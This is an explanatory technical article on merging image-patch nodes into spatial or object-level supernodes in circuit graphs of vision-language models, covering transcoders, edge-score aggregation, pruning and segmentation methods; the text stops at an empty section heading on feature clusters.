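# Grouping image patches into spatial or object-level supernodes in circuit graphs of multimodal models

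## What is a circuit graph of a multimodal model, and why do images make it hard to read?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Circuit graphs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs. A circuit graph is a directed graph whose nodes are internal parts of the model and whose edges estimate how much one part contributes to another. In a text-only model, each node belongs to a word or a piece of a word. When the input includes an image, the model processes it as a grid of small squares, and the graph has separate nodes for each position in the grid. A single photograph of a dog can add thousands of nodes, many of which respond to the same brown fur.

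Analysts simplify crowded graphs by merging several nodes into a supernode, which they draw and analyse as one. An obvious way to group nodes in an image is by location, so that everything in one cell of a coarse grid, or everything inside the outline of a dog, becomes one node. This makes the graph smaller and gives its nodes familiar names. It is less clear whether the smaller graph still describes what causes what inside the model, and no published study seems to have built a full circuit graph on segmented objects and then tested it by intervention. Most of the evidence comes from related work on text circuits, image-region scoring and image classifiers.

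### From a picture to image tokens

Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, is a good running example because *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it. The paper presents its framework as the first for tracing circuits in a model of this kind.

The picture first goes through a separate network, a vision encoder called SigLIP. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels, so the software resizes whatever the user supplies. The encoder cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 4,096 patches into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through attention layers. Each layer computes how much weight to give the other patches for every patch, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that patch's vector. By the last layer, the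 vector for a patch on the dog's ear can therefore carry information about the lead, the grass and the person at the edge of the frame.

Next, the model averages neighbouring vectors into a 16 by 16 grid, and a linear projection brings the 256 results to the width that the language model expects (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). These 256 vectors are the image tokens. Each one pools a block of 4 by 4 patches, or 56 by 56 pixels. If the tip of the dog's ear and the sofa behind it fall into the same block, they share a token. The model's design therefore groups the picture by location before any analysis begins, and no later change to the language model's graph can undo that grouping.

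The number of image tokens is not always 256. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model with a similar design, which has variants with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 image tokens. Gemma 3 also uses more than 256 when a user turns on its Pan & Scan option, which divides a long or detailed picture into non-overlapping crops and sends each crop through the encoder at full size. A dog that straddles two crops then has tokens in both.

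The prompt's image and text tokens pass together through the language model, which has 34 layers in the 4B version. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Text tokens can use information only from earlier positions, but image tokens in Gemma 3 can also use information from later image tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a more likely token.

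### Features, transcoders and edges

The neurons inside an MLP make poor nodes for a graph, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers prefer features. A feature is a learned direction in a layer's activations that is meant to stand for one interpretable property, such as fur or the digit 3. To find features, Yang and colleagues train a transcoder for every MLP in the language model. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, and it works in two steps:

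z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc compares the input x with a large number of learned directions, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The expansion factor of 64 in Yang and colleagues' training settings works out to 163,840 directions per layer. The transcoder keeps only the features with the 48 largest values, and the decoder matrix W_dec adds up the output vectors of these features. What the transcoder fails to reproduce, MLP(x) − TC(x), goes into the graph as an error node. As an indication of this error's size, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained transcoders on the same model with 64 active features per position, and these left about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained, averaged over the layers.

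An attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on text models at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. Besides error nodes, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the active features. Each feature node represents one feature at one layer and one token position. Images make the graph hard to read because the same feature can be active at many positions. If a fur feature in layer 12 is active on 40 image tokens, it adds 40 nodes.

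An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) measures how much the input of the target changes per unit of that activation. To get w, one takes the vector that the source feature writes into the residual stream, carries it through the attention layers and residual connections between the two nodes, and measures how much of it points in the direction that the target's encoder picks up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fur feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a later dog feature. The edge is then 1.2. A whisker feature with activation 2 and weight −0.5 contributes −1.0. Adding the edges from all the other sources, error nodes included, gives the total input of the dog feature before its own threshold applies.

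The edges add up in this way because of the set-up, since a transformer is far from linear. The transcoders replace the MLPs, which removes one source of nonlinearity. To remove the others, the analyst runs the model once on the chosen input, records the attention weights and normalisation factors, and holds them at those values. The only operations left between two features are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

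However, the graph holds only for this picture and this prompt, and it leaves out how the model computed the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a multiple-choice question, where the graph traces the answer "B" back to the token "B" but omits how the model determined that B was correct, because that information affects the answer through attention. This omission may well be a bigger problem for questions about pictures. When a user asks for the colour of the dog, the model presumably has to attend to the dog's tokens. A graph with frozen attention would trace "brown" back to those tokens without showing why the model took the colour from the dog and not from the sofa.

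The graphs also leave out the vision encoder. In those of Yang and colleagues, the image enters as 256 vectors that have already been computed. To see which part of the image a token reflects, they take the attention heads with the most concentrated weights in the encoder's last layers, multiply the attention matrices together and overlay the result on the image as a heat map. They acknowledge that the maps are sometimes hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region. To claim that a token reflects the dog, a researcher has to rely on either maps like these or the token's position in the grid.

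### How large the graph gets

With 256 image tokens, 34 layers and 48 active features per token in each layer, one image can add 417,792 active features to the graph before pruning. A dog that covers a quarter of the image accounts for 104,448 of them. Image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so a feature on any image token can feed a feature on any other in a later layer. This gives a calculated maximum of about 85 billion edges among the image features alone, though most would be close to zero.

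Pruning removes most of the possible nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score for each node by ignoring the signs of the edges, scaling each node's incoming edges to sum to one, multiplying the weights along every path to the output and adding up the paths. Yang and colleagues rank features by a partial version of this score and admit at most 7,500 feature nodes, text included. They then keep nodes up to 80 per cent of the cumulative influence and edges up to 98 per cent, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. That is less than half a per cent of the possible total, but still far too many to take in. Default pruning left 55 nodes for an acronym prompt in the 18-layer text model of Ameisen and colleagues, though the models, transcoders and thresholds differ, so this comparison is only rough.

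Pruning poses a particular problem for images because a cut-off on individual nodes favours influence concentrated in one node over influence spread across many. If sixty fur nodes each contribute a little, most of them can fall below the cut-off, while a single node with a fraction of their combined influence stays. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with images, but it is a reason to care whether nodes are merged before or after pruning.

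Much of what remains is repetition. Yang and colleagues frequently saw many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph, and they suspect this happens because each of their transcoders covers only one layer. When the model carries the same property through ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn a feature for it. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe the same redundancy in text models and offer software for the usual remedy, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues show a text example in which a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen collapses into features of the first layer. They also warn that the simplified graph may no longer follow the model's real sequence of steps. For images, repetition would remain because cross-layer transcoders merge features across layers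 but not across positions, so the fur feature on 40 tokens would still make 40 nodes.

Then there is the bill, which Yang and colleagues give in some detail:

| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | about 60 hours on 8 H100 processors |
| Computing one graph for a simple question about an image | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Computing activations to interpret one graph of about 1,000 features | 20 H100 hours |
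| Heat maps for 28,000 images | about 2 hours on one H100, and some 2 terabytes of storage |

Training happens only once, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open set of transcoders and related tools for Gemma 3, may let others skip it. Its users would do well to check the reconstruction error on image tokens first, because Yang and colleagues found lower error in every layer when they trained on text and images than when they trained on text alone, though they tested each version on the kind of data it was trained on. Interpretation has to be repeated for every new image, and for a graph of a thousand features it takes sixty times as much machine time as computing the graph.

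The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* explains why. To label a feature, researchers collect inputs that activate it strongly and look for what they have in common. A paragraph of a few hundred text tokens can supply hundreds of useful examples. An image supplies 256 tokens, but most images are too plain for all of them to activate distinct features, and in bad cases all 256 are no more informative than a single text token. Yang and colleagues therefore analyse only the features in the graph at hand, and they add 20 to 100 pictures on the same theme from the internet. Adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the features in their sea otter graph noticeably easier to label, but they still could not reliably identify the colours, patterns and other fine detail that they believe the lower layers contain.

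### Checking a graph against the model

A survey of circuit research on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, treats finished attribution graphs as hypotheses about the model that interventions should confirm or correct. One such intervention is ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the input or the activations and measuring how the output changes. Another is activation patching, which means replacing an activation with its value from another input, such as a different picture. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit matches what the model computes, as measured by interventions like these.

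In a simple example of ablation, Damianos and colleagues score each image position for its contribution to a word in a caption, zero out the ten highest-scoring positions, and measure how far the word's probability falls. As a control, they pair images with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", where the image should not matter. Ablating the top positions in these cases hardly changes the probability.

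Yang and colleagues intervene on a feature by setting it to a chosen value, multiplying the difference from its original activation by the feature's decoder vector, and adding the result to the residual stream. When they swap visual features of Mars for those of Earth in this way, the model's answer changes. However, they ran all of these experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection. The experiments support a claim about this replacement model, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how far the claim applies to the original Gemma.

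Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their graphs match the underlying model, for text. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first in the underlying model. When they perturbed the linearised model and the real one in the same way, the resulting changes were similar in direction one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over the following layers. Even a graph that keeps every node is therefore an approximation, and merging nodes adds another.

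### Grouping by role and grouping by place

The word "supernode" comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used it for a text model. In one example, the model has to produce an acronym for the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital", each tuned to different spellings and contexts. On this prompt only the initial D matters, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers drew them as one box. They generally wanted the features in a box to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They grouped the features by hand instead, which they say is laborious and probably loses information.

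Yang and colleagues adopted the practice for images. Human experts look through the graph for features that represent similar concepts or have similar effects on the model, group them into functional supernodes, and sum the attributions between the members of one supernode and those of another. In the supplement's sea otter graph, one feature stood for sea lions, probably because the two animals look alike. Another responded to animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea cucumbers, and a third covered the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. These labels describe the model's associations but don't identify which part of the photograph activated each feature.

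The method depends on people, which Yang and colleagues list among its main limitations because it prevents quantitative evaluation. They also studied only one model, and in tasks such as sums shown as pictures they could not always tell a feature that does the calculation from one that represents its result. For text, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite a figure of one to two researcher-hours per graph and instead use a language model to group features based on a short description of each, for between 3 and 61 cents. On 100 questions of the form "the capital of the state containing Dallas", their pipeline found the group for the intermediate step, here Texas, 97 times. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes functional groups in text models using the inputs that drive a group and the outputs it promotes. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues ignores a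 feature's layer and position, which may do little harm in a sentence but would put the fur of two dogs in a photograph into one group.

Grouping by place merges nodes according to their token position. The analyst first divides the image tokens into groups, ideally as a partition, in which every token belongs to exactly one group, and then merges the nodes whose tokens fall in the same group. The result is a spatial supernode, also called an object-level supernode if its tokens cover one object or one part of an object. A functional supernode for fur would include fur nodes from the dog, a second dog and perhaps the rug, whereas an object-level supernode for the dog would include nodes for its fur, brownness, ear outline and posture, along with whatever else the model stores at those tokens.

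Damianos and colleagues come close to grouping features by place. They map each image token back to its pixels and add up the contributions of all features in all layers at that position. The result is a heat map with one number per position, showing how important that position is for a word. The map has no edges between regions, and its squares are not joined into objects. When they trace circuits, they link individual squares to words.

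The most obvious benefit of grouping by place is a graph small enough to fit on a page, with a dozen regions instead of 256 positions. The regions are also easier to name. Anyone can see that a set of tokens covers the dog, whereas labeling a functional group requires interpreting its features first, which takes the work described above. A region's label is less informative, though, because it gives only the location of the information, not its content. Grouping also cuts the number of interventions. Ablating 256 image tokens one at a time takes 256 runs of the model, and testing every pair to find tokens that can stand in for each other takes another 32,640. With a dozen regions, the single tests take 12 runs and the pair tests take 66.

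## How does a set of patch nodes become one node?

Once an analyst has decided which image tokens belong together, merging their nodes is mostly routine. The analyst replaces each node's token label with the label of its region, then merges all edges between the same two labels into one. The meaning of the finished graph depends on whether the analyst keeps different features in a region separate and how they combine the scores of the merged edges.

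### The procedure

No published study seems to have applied the whole procedure to the image regions of an attribution graph. But an analyst can easily assemble it from the graphs of Yang and colleagues and the text method that Haklay, Orgad and colleagues introduced in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). Each feature node starts with the label (f, ℓ, p), for its feature, layer and token position. The analyst then takes these steps.

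1. Choose a partition, which gives every image token p a region r(p), such as "dog" or "sofa". Text tokens can stay on their own.
2. Relabel each node from (f, ℓ, p) to (f, ℓ, r(p)). Nodes with the same label become one node.
3. Relabel both ends of each edge. An edge from a token on the dog to a token on the sofa becomes a dog-to-sofa edge.
4. Combine the scores of all edges that have the same pair of labels.
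5. Prune the smaller graph.
6. For every edge that survives, look up the original edges behind it. The model itself has no dog node, so any intervention has to act on the original tokens.

If the analyst combines scores by adding them, the edge from a group R to a group S is

A(R→S) = Σ_{s in R} Σ_{t in S} A(s→t)

where s runs over the nodes in R and t over the nodes in S. The saving in edges is larger than the saving in nodes because it applies at both ends. Gemma 3's 256 image tokens form 65,536 ordered pairs of positions, and twelve regions form 144.

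Some edges start and end in the same region, such as an edge from the dog in layer 12 to the dog in layer 20. These are ordinary edges as long as the layers stay separate. If the analyst merges the layers too, these edges become loops, and the graph can have cycles that make it hard to read as a sequence of causes.

### Do the features stay separate?

The relabelling in step 2 merges positions but leaves features alone. If a fur feature in layer 12 is active on 30 dog tokens and 10 rug tokens, its 40 nodes become two, one for fur on the dog and one for fur on the rug. An analyst who wants a smaller graph can drop f from the label as well, which leaves a single dog node for each layer. Dropping ℓ leaves one node per region. For the Gemma 3 4B graph, twelve regions give these numbers before pruning:

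| What the analyst merges | Feature nodes left for the image |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 417,792 |
| Tokens in a region | between 19,584 and 417,792 |
| Tokens and features in a region | 408 |
| Tokens, features and layers in a region | 12 |

The range for merging tokens alone is wide because the result depends on how many features the tokens in a region share. If all the tokens in each region activate the same 48 features in each of the 34 layers, the graph shrinks to 19,584 nodes, and if they share none, it does not shrink. Real images must fall in between, and a plain lawn should compress better than a dog. Near-duplicate features reduce the saving, since two features that both respond to fur keep separate labels.

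So an analyst who wants a graph that fits on a page has to either prune heavily or merge features. Merging loses content and also makes edges harder to interpret. A dog node that contains all features at its tokens may include one that raises the score of the answer "dog" and another that lowers it. An edge into this node sums the contributions to both, so the meaning of a positive value is unclear. With separate features, each edge at least has one kind of source and one kind of target.

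### The precedent from text

Haklay and colleagues did not use features. The nodes of their graphs are attention heads and MLPs, each at a particular token position, and different heads never merge. To score an edge, they use edge attribution patching, which estimates what activation patching would do without running the model again for every edge:

g(e) ≈ (z* − z)ᵀ ∇M

Here z is the source node's output on the original prompt, and z* is its output on an altered prompt. M is a measure of the model's answer, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong word, and ∇M is its gradient with respect to the target node's input.

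That formula works when both nodes are at the same position. To connect nodes at different positions, Haklay and colleagues score three separate edges into each attention head. One carries the value, which is the information the head moves, and the other two carry the key and the query, which together determine how much attention one position pays to another. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out the key and query edges. A region graph with all three edges could show that the word "colour" in a question affects which patches a head attends to, as well as what the head copies from them.

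Keeping positions separate makes the graph much larger. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small, a text model, at around 10,000 when each component counts once for the whole prompt. With separate positions, Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges on average for prompts of about 15 tokens. The count for the larger model Llama-3-8B is almost 26 million.

Averaging such a graph over many prompts requires knowing which tokens correspond. This is trivial when every prompt has the same length and structure, but the length can change when one sentence is about a "war" and the next is about the "Black Plague". Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens with a common role, such as the subject of the sentence. The list of spans for a dataset is its schema. Every token must belong to exactly one span, so a schema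 is a partition in the sense used for images.

The schema defines an abstract computation graph, which is the graph the model would have for a prompt with one token per span. For an edge e between two components at two spans, the score is

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_{e′ in f_x(e)} g_x(e′)

The score of an edge e is the sum of the scores of the token-level edges f_x(e) that run between its components and spans in example x, averaged over all examples in the dataset D. A greedy search then builds the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. At the end, it drops any node that no path connects to the input.

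To evaluate an abstract circuit, Haklay and colleagues expand each of its edges into all the token-level edges it represents, ablate everything else in the full model, and check how often the model still produces the same next token. They include every token-level edge in the group, useful or not, and count them all towards the circuit's size. An analyst working with image regions might want to restore only the strongest of these edges, but the test would then apply to a selection of patches rather than the grouped graph.

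On GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. Faithfulness also depended on how the prompt was divided into spans. In one task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. A schema written by people split the start year into two spans, "17" and "41". A language model that wrote a schema from the prompts alone put all four digits into one span, and the resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes, although they improved as they grew. When the researchers also gave it the tokens that strongly influenced the answer, it split the year as the people had. Haklay and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for a schema, and the same will be true of regions.

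### Cancellation and overestimation

Before this work, researchers usually added up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so an edge with a strong effect at two positions seems to have none. They call the opposite problem overestimation, because an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank an edge with a large effect at one.

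They measured both effects on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". For cancellation, they ranked edges once by the sum of absolute scores over positions and once by the absolute value of the sum of signed scores. Among the top 1 per cent of edges, 17.1 per cent of one list was missing from the other. When they instead applied one rule to different subsets of the data as a control, the lists differed by 3.9 per cent. For overestimation, they compared the absolute sum with the largest absolute score at any position, and 17.5 per cent of the top edges changed, compared with 3.6 per cent in the control. In the top 10 per cent of edges, the disagreement fell to about 12 per cent for both effects, with controls just above 2 per cent.

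These figures measure how much the choice of rule matters for one small text model on one task. They don't show which ranking is correct. The schema formula also adds signed scores within each span, so positive and negative scores can again cancel. This risk is minor in a span of one or two tokens but greater for a dog that covers 64 patches.

### Four ways to combine the same edges

To compare the rules, suppose each patch has its own image token and an analyst wants to know what drives one later feature. The dog covers four patches, which contribute +5, +3, −6 and −1 to the feature. The grass covers 160 patches, which contribute +0.1 each.

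| Rule | Dog | Grass | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 16 | The direct loss to the target if the whole region's contributions disappear |
| Absolute sum | 15 | 16 | The total size of the contributions, whatever their direction |
| Maximum, ignoring signs | 6 | 0.1 | The strongest single patch |
| Mean absolute value | 3.75 | 0.1 | The strength of an average patch |

The dog seems almost irrelevant under the signed sum, even though ablating its third patch alone would raise the target's input by 6. It scores higher under the absolute sum but still ranks just below the grass. The other two rules rank the dog well above the grass.

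None of these answers is wrong. In an attribution graph, the signed sum has an exact meaning, because a target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If all four dog contributions are scaled by the same factor, their direct effect on the linearised target is that factor times their sum, 1. If the target feature stands for "outdoors", the grass's total of 16 may be what the analyst wants to know, and no single patch would reveal it. Calling this total an overestimate assumes the aim is a small circuit, in which 160 weak edges are a poor use of space. The maximum is the better rule for finding out whether a region contains anything worth a closer look.

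The rules also respond differently to where the region borders are drawn. If the lawn is divided into four equal parts, each has a signed sum of 4, so the total is still 16. Sums are therefore consistent between coarse and fine graphs, but they favour large regions. The mean corrects for size but is sensitive to loose outlines. If the dog region also includes twelve neighbouring patches that contribute nothing, its mean absolute value drops from 3.75 to 0.94, while the other three numbers stay the same.

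A simple safeguard is to store positive and negative contributions separately, which gives +8 and −7 for the dog and +16 and 0 for the grass. Methods that group features by role can avoid the problem earlier, when they choose each group's members. *ADAG* builds groups that rarely contain features with opposing effects on the output, since a mixed group would respond weakly to steering. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* separates features that promote a word from those that suppress it. A region includes everything inside its outline, so its positive and negative contributions have to be kept separate in the edges.

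*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also leaves weak or isolated features ungrouped. This is sensible for a tidy diagram of a sentence, but in the example it would discard each grass patch individually and lose their combined total of 16.

Pruning before merging has the same effect. A cut-off of 0.5 on the original edges deletes all 160 grass edges and keeps the four from the dog, which then merge into an edge of 1. If the analyst merges first by signed sum and then applies a cut-off of 2, the grass edge is kept and the dog edge is deleted. Merging first doesn't require storing all the billions of possible edges. One backward pass through the linearised model gives the contributions of all sources to a target, and the software can add them up by region as it goes.

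Papers combine scores in different ways, often without drawing attention to the choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ranks components by adding signed scores over all positions, so positive and negative scores can cancel. *Beyond Patching* describes unit scores that add the absolute values of each unit's edges. Two grouped graphs of the same photograph could therefore assign different importance to the dog simply because of how the scores were added.

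### From sentences to pictures

Most of the text method works unchanged for regions, because the relabelling, the sum and the expansion don't require a group's tokens to be consecutive.

Image regions do not need the fixed order that spans need in text. In GPT-2, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the order of two spans determines which way their edges run. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to treat "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the version with "John and Mary" as two separate datasets, because a schema covering both would have needed a single span for both names, which would have mixed their signals. Attention between Gemma 3's image tokens runs both ways, so the same edges are available whether the dog sits left or right of the sofa. Even a model whose tokens could attend only to earlier ones would have edges both ways between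 the two regions, because it would process the image row by row, and each region's tokens in one row would come before the other region's tokens in the next.

Size is a more serious difference. Spans usually contain a few tokens, whereas regions can contain dozens and vary widely in size within one picture. The disagreements of about 17 per cent came from pooling some 15 positions. When 64 or 160 are pooled, more effects can cancel out and more small effects can add up, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on images.

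When an image token covers part of the dog's ear and part of the sofa, the partition has to assign the whole token to one region. If that region is the dog, the sofa's share of the token's score also counts toward the dog.

### Matching regions across many images

When analysts graph a single photograph, they can name the regions after whatever is in them, without matching them to regions in other graphs. But a claim about how a model usually identifies dogs requires averaging over many photographs, so the dog edge in one graph has to correspond to the dog edge in the next.

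Grid cells are easy to match across images by location, but their contents change. For example, if a dog appears equally often in each cell of a twelve-cell grid, always fits inside one cell, and always contributes 6 to the answer, the averaged graph has twelve edges of 0.5, and the dog's contribution no longer appears as a single edge. If every photograph instead has a region labelled "dog", the average edge from that region is 6.

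The regions therefore need roles that match across images, such as "the object in the question", "other objects" and "background". In a sentence, grammar or a template supplies these roles, but a photograph may contain two dogs or none. Haklay and colleagues allow empty spans when a prompt lacks some part of the schema. An image schema could do the same, but counting missing objects as zero would distort the averages. If half the photographs have no sofa, the sofa edge's average score would be half of its average over the photographs that do, even if the effect is strong whenever a sofa appears.

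Another option is to build a graph for each input and match the groups afterwards. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this for two text prompts, one that leads from Dallas to the capital of Texas and one that leads from Oakland to the capital of California. Features that stayed in the same group in both graphs accounted for roughly half of the total influence. Another 29 features appeared in both graphs but changed group, 27 of them as expected, for instance from a group that promotes "Austin" to one that promotes "Sacramento". For photographs, the equivalent would be a feature that moves from the dog group in one graph to the cat group in the next.

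Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, faced the matching problem in three vision-language models, including Gemma 3 12B. For tasks such as counting, they compared the circuit for objects shown in a picture with the circuit for objects listed in words. Their circuits keep every image position separate. Each component is an attention head or MLP neuron at one position, and its score is an absolute value averaged over prompts. They require each position to hold the same type of token in every prompt. For image tokens, this matches locations but not necessarily what they show, so position 70 may show a banana in one prompt and something else in another.

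On average, the circuits for pictures needed 15 per cent of the components and those for text 7 per cent, which Nikankin and colleagues attribute to the larger number of image tokens. Variation in where objects appear may be another reason, since a head that processes the counted object has to be in the circuit at every position where the object tends to appear. Consistent with this, arithmetic had the smallest picture circuit in all three models, and the researchers had printed the sum in the centre of a white image. However, in two of the models no text circuit was smaller than the one for arithmetic either, so the task may just be simpler.

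Nikankin and colleagues pool the image positions only when they compare pictures with lists, because no single word corresponds to a single patch. When they swap the list-processing part of a circuit with the picture-processing part, they switch each component on at all positions, regardless of where it was active. Faithfulness then fell to the level of randomly chosen components. Losing the position information probably didn't cause this drop, because switching a component on everywhere leaves more of the model intact. The result supports their view that models process pictures and lists differently, but it doesn't show whether pooling is safe within one picture.

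Pooling all image positions is the coarsest possible partition, and some studies use it from the start. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all image tokens and then restores one component at a time to its clean value. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) build circuits for image classifiers from whole attention heads and MLPs. They use segmentation masks only to create the altered images for activation patching, by erasing the object and filling the hole with plausible background. Because their nodes have no positions to match, they can combine 128 images of a class wherever the object appears. In one classifier, fewer than 10 per cent of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the class. Such a circuit can show that a head matters for recognising corgis, but not whether the head relies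 on the dog or the lawn.

At the other extreme, *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) keeps single positions as nodes in a vision-language model that locates objects. When the measure of success changed, positions 297 and 302 stayed among the most important visual sources, but the next most important changed from 138 to 301 and 303. If 301, 302 and 303 were grouped into one region, the addition of 301 and 303 would count as a change within a single node. This grouping could remove noise or hide a real difference, depending on what the three tokens contribute, which can't be determined from their positions alone.

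## How are the groups drawn, and which partitions work best?

An analyst can group patches by position alone, by pixel colour, by object outlines, or by features a neural network computes for each patch. Researchers use all four methods to segment images or to score image regions. No study seems to have compared all four on one vision-language model, so the evidence for any of them comes from partial comparisons and from the errors each tends to make.

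### Grid cells

The simplest partition merges blocks of b by b neighbouring image tokens. With rows and columns counted from zero, the token in row i and column j goes to the cell

r(i, j) = (⌊i/b⌋, ⌊j/b⌋)

where the brackets mean rounding down. On Gemma 3's 16 by 16 grid, b = 2 gives 64 cells, b = 4 gives 16 and b = 8 gives 4. The method needs no second model and no threshold, and every token lands in exactly one cell of known size.

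A common grid also helps when comparing methods that produce scores at different resolutions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a way to score parts of a model for their influence on its output, and includes a test on an image classifier with one picture of a dog and a cat. Some rival methods score single pixels, so the paper sums their scores within each cell of the classifier's 14 by 14 patch grid before comparing methods.

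The typical error is to split an object across cells that also contain its surroundings. With b = 4, each cell is 224 pixels wide in Gemma 3's 896-pixel picture. A 448-by-448-pixel object fills exactly four cells if its edges line up with the grid. If it moves 112 pixels to the right and 112 down, it touches nine cells and fills only one, so the other eight nodes mix the object with its surroundings. Smaller cells reduce this error but bring back many of the nodes that grouping was meant to remove.

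### Superpixels

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The best-known algorithm is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), whose steps appear in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). SLIC spaces k centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats until the result settles. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

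D = √( d_c² + m² (d_s / S)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour and d_s is the distance in pixels. Colour is measured in the Lab colour space, where pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. S is the spacing of the initial centres, which is √(N/k) for a picture of N pixels. The setting m determines how much position counts. A high m gives compact, almost square regions, while a low m gives ragged ones that follow colour edges closely.

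Suppose an analyst asks for 64 superpixels in an 896 by 896 image, so S is 112. A pixel on the tip of a brown dog's ear lies 60 pixels from the nearest centre on the dog and 30 from a centre on a brown sofa. Its colour differs by 2 from the dog's centre and by 4 from the sofa's. With m = 10, a common choice, the combined distances are 5.7 to the dog and 4.8 to the sofa, so the pixel joins the sofa. With m = 1, they are 2.1 and 4.0, so it joins the dog.

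SLIC uses no information about objects, so a brown dog on a brown sofa loses part of its outline, and a black-and-white dog breaks into several regions. Thin objects are also difficult. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) draws superpixels with a small neural network instead of a classical algorithm, mainly for speed, but also because the network better preserves thin boundaries such as those of a broom. It divides each image into 196 superpixels to match the 14 by 14 patches of a standard encoder. That number suits an encoder, but a graph needs far fewer regions than tokens.

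### Segmentation masks

A mask is the set of pixels that belong to one object or one part of it. Human annotations provide reliable, named masks, but only for the pictures and categories in a dataset. For other pictures, the analyst needs a segmentation model. *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* (2024) favors the "segment everything" mode of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) over superpixels and segmentation by category, because SAM's masks follow meaningful parts and don't depend on a fixed list of categories.

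In this mode, the software prompts SAM with a grid of points. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025) describes how SAM returns three nested masks for each point, covering a whole object, a part and a smaller part. This produces up to 150 masks per picture on average, and many overlap, so they need further processing to form a partition. The paper's method keeps the whole-object masks and uses parts only where no whole is available, which leaves about 40 regions.

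Tiwary, Dutta and Prathosh (2026) do the opposite in *SPiXSeg*, which finds the object a phrase describes by having a vision-language model choose among regions. To make the regions, they prompt SAM 3.1 with a 32 by 32 grid of points, remove near-duplicate masks and keep the 64 with the highest predicted quality. They then go through the masks from largest to smallest, assigning any overlapping pixels to the smaller mask. A dog's collar, for example, remains a separate region and is excluded from the dog's region. On a standard set of photographs, this gives about 50 regions per picture.

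The better order depends on the question. Whole objects are better for finding out whether an answer comes from the dog or the sofa. Telling whether it comes from the ears or the muzzle requires parts, and an analyst who keeps the parts can still record which ones make up the dog and add up their edges later.

Segmentation models miss some borders, and choosing among their regions can't fix this. Tiwary and colleagues calculated how closely the best possible selection of their regions matches human masks, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With up to 64 regions per picture, the average was 89.0 for SAM 3.1 and 80.0 for EPOC, which predicts boundaries directly. Speed is less of a problem. Tiwary and colleagues' whole system takes 0.95 seconds for a new picture, most of it to extract the regions, whereas Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes to compute one attribution graph.

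### Clusters of patch features

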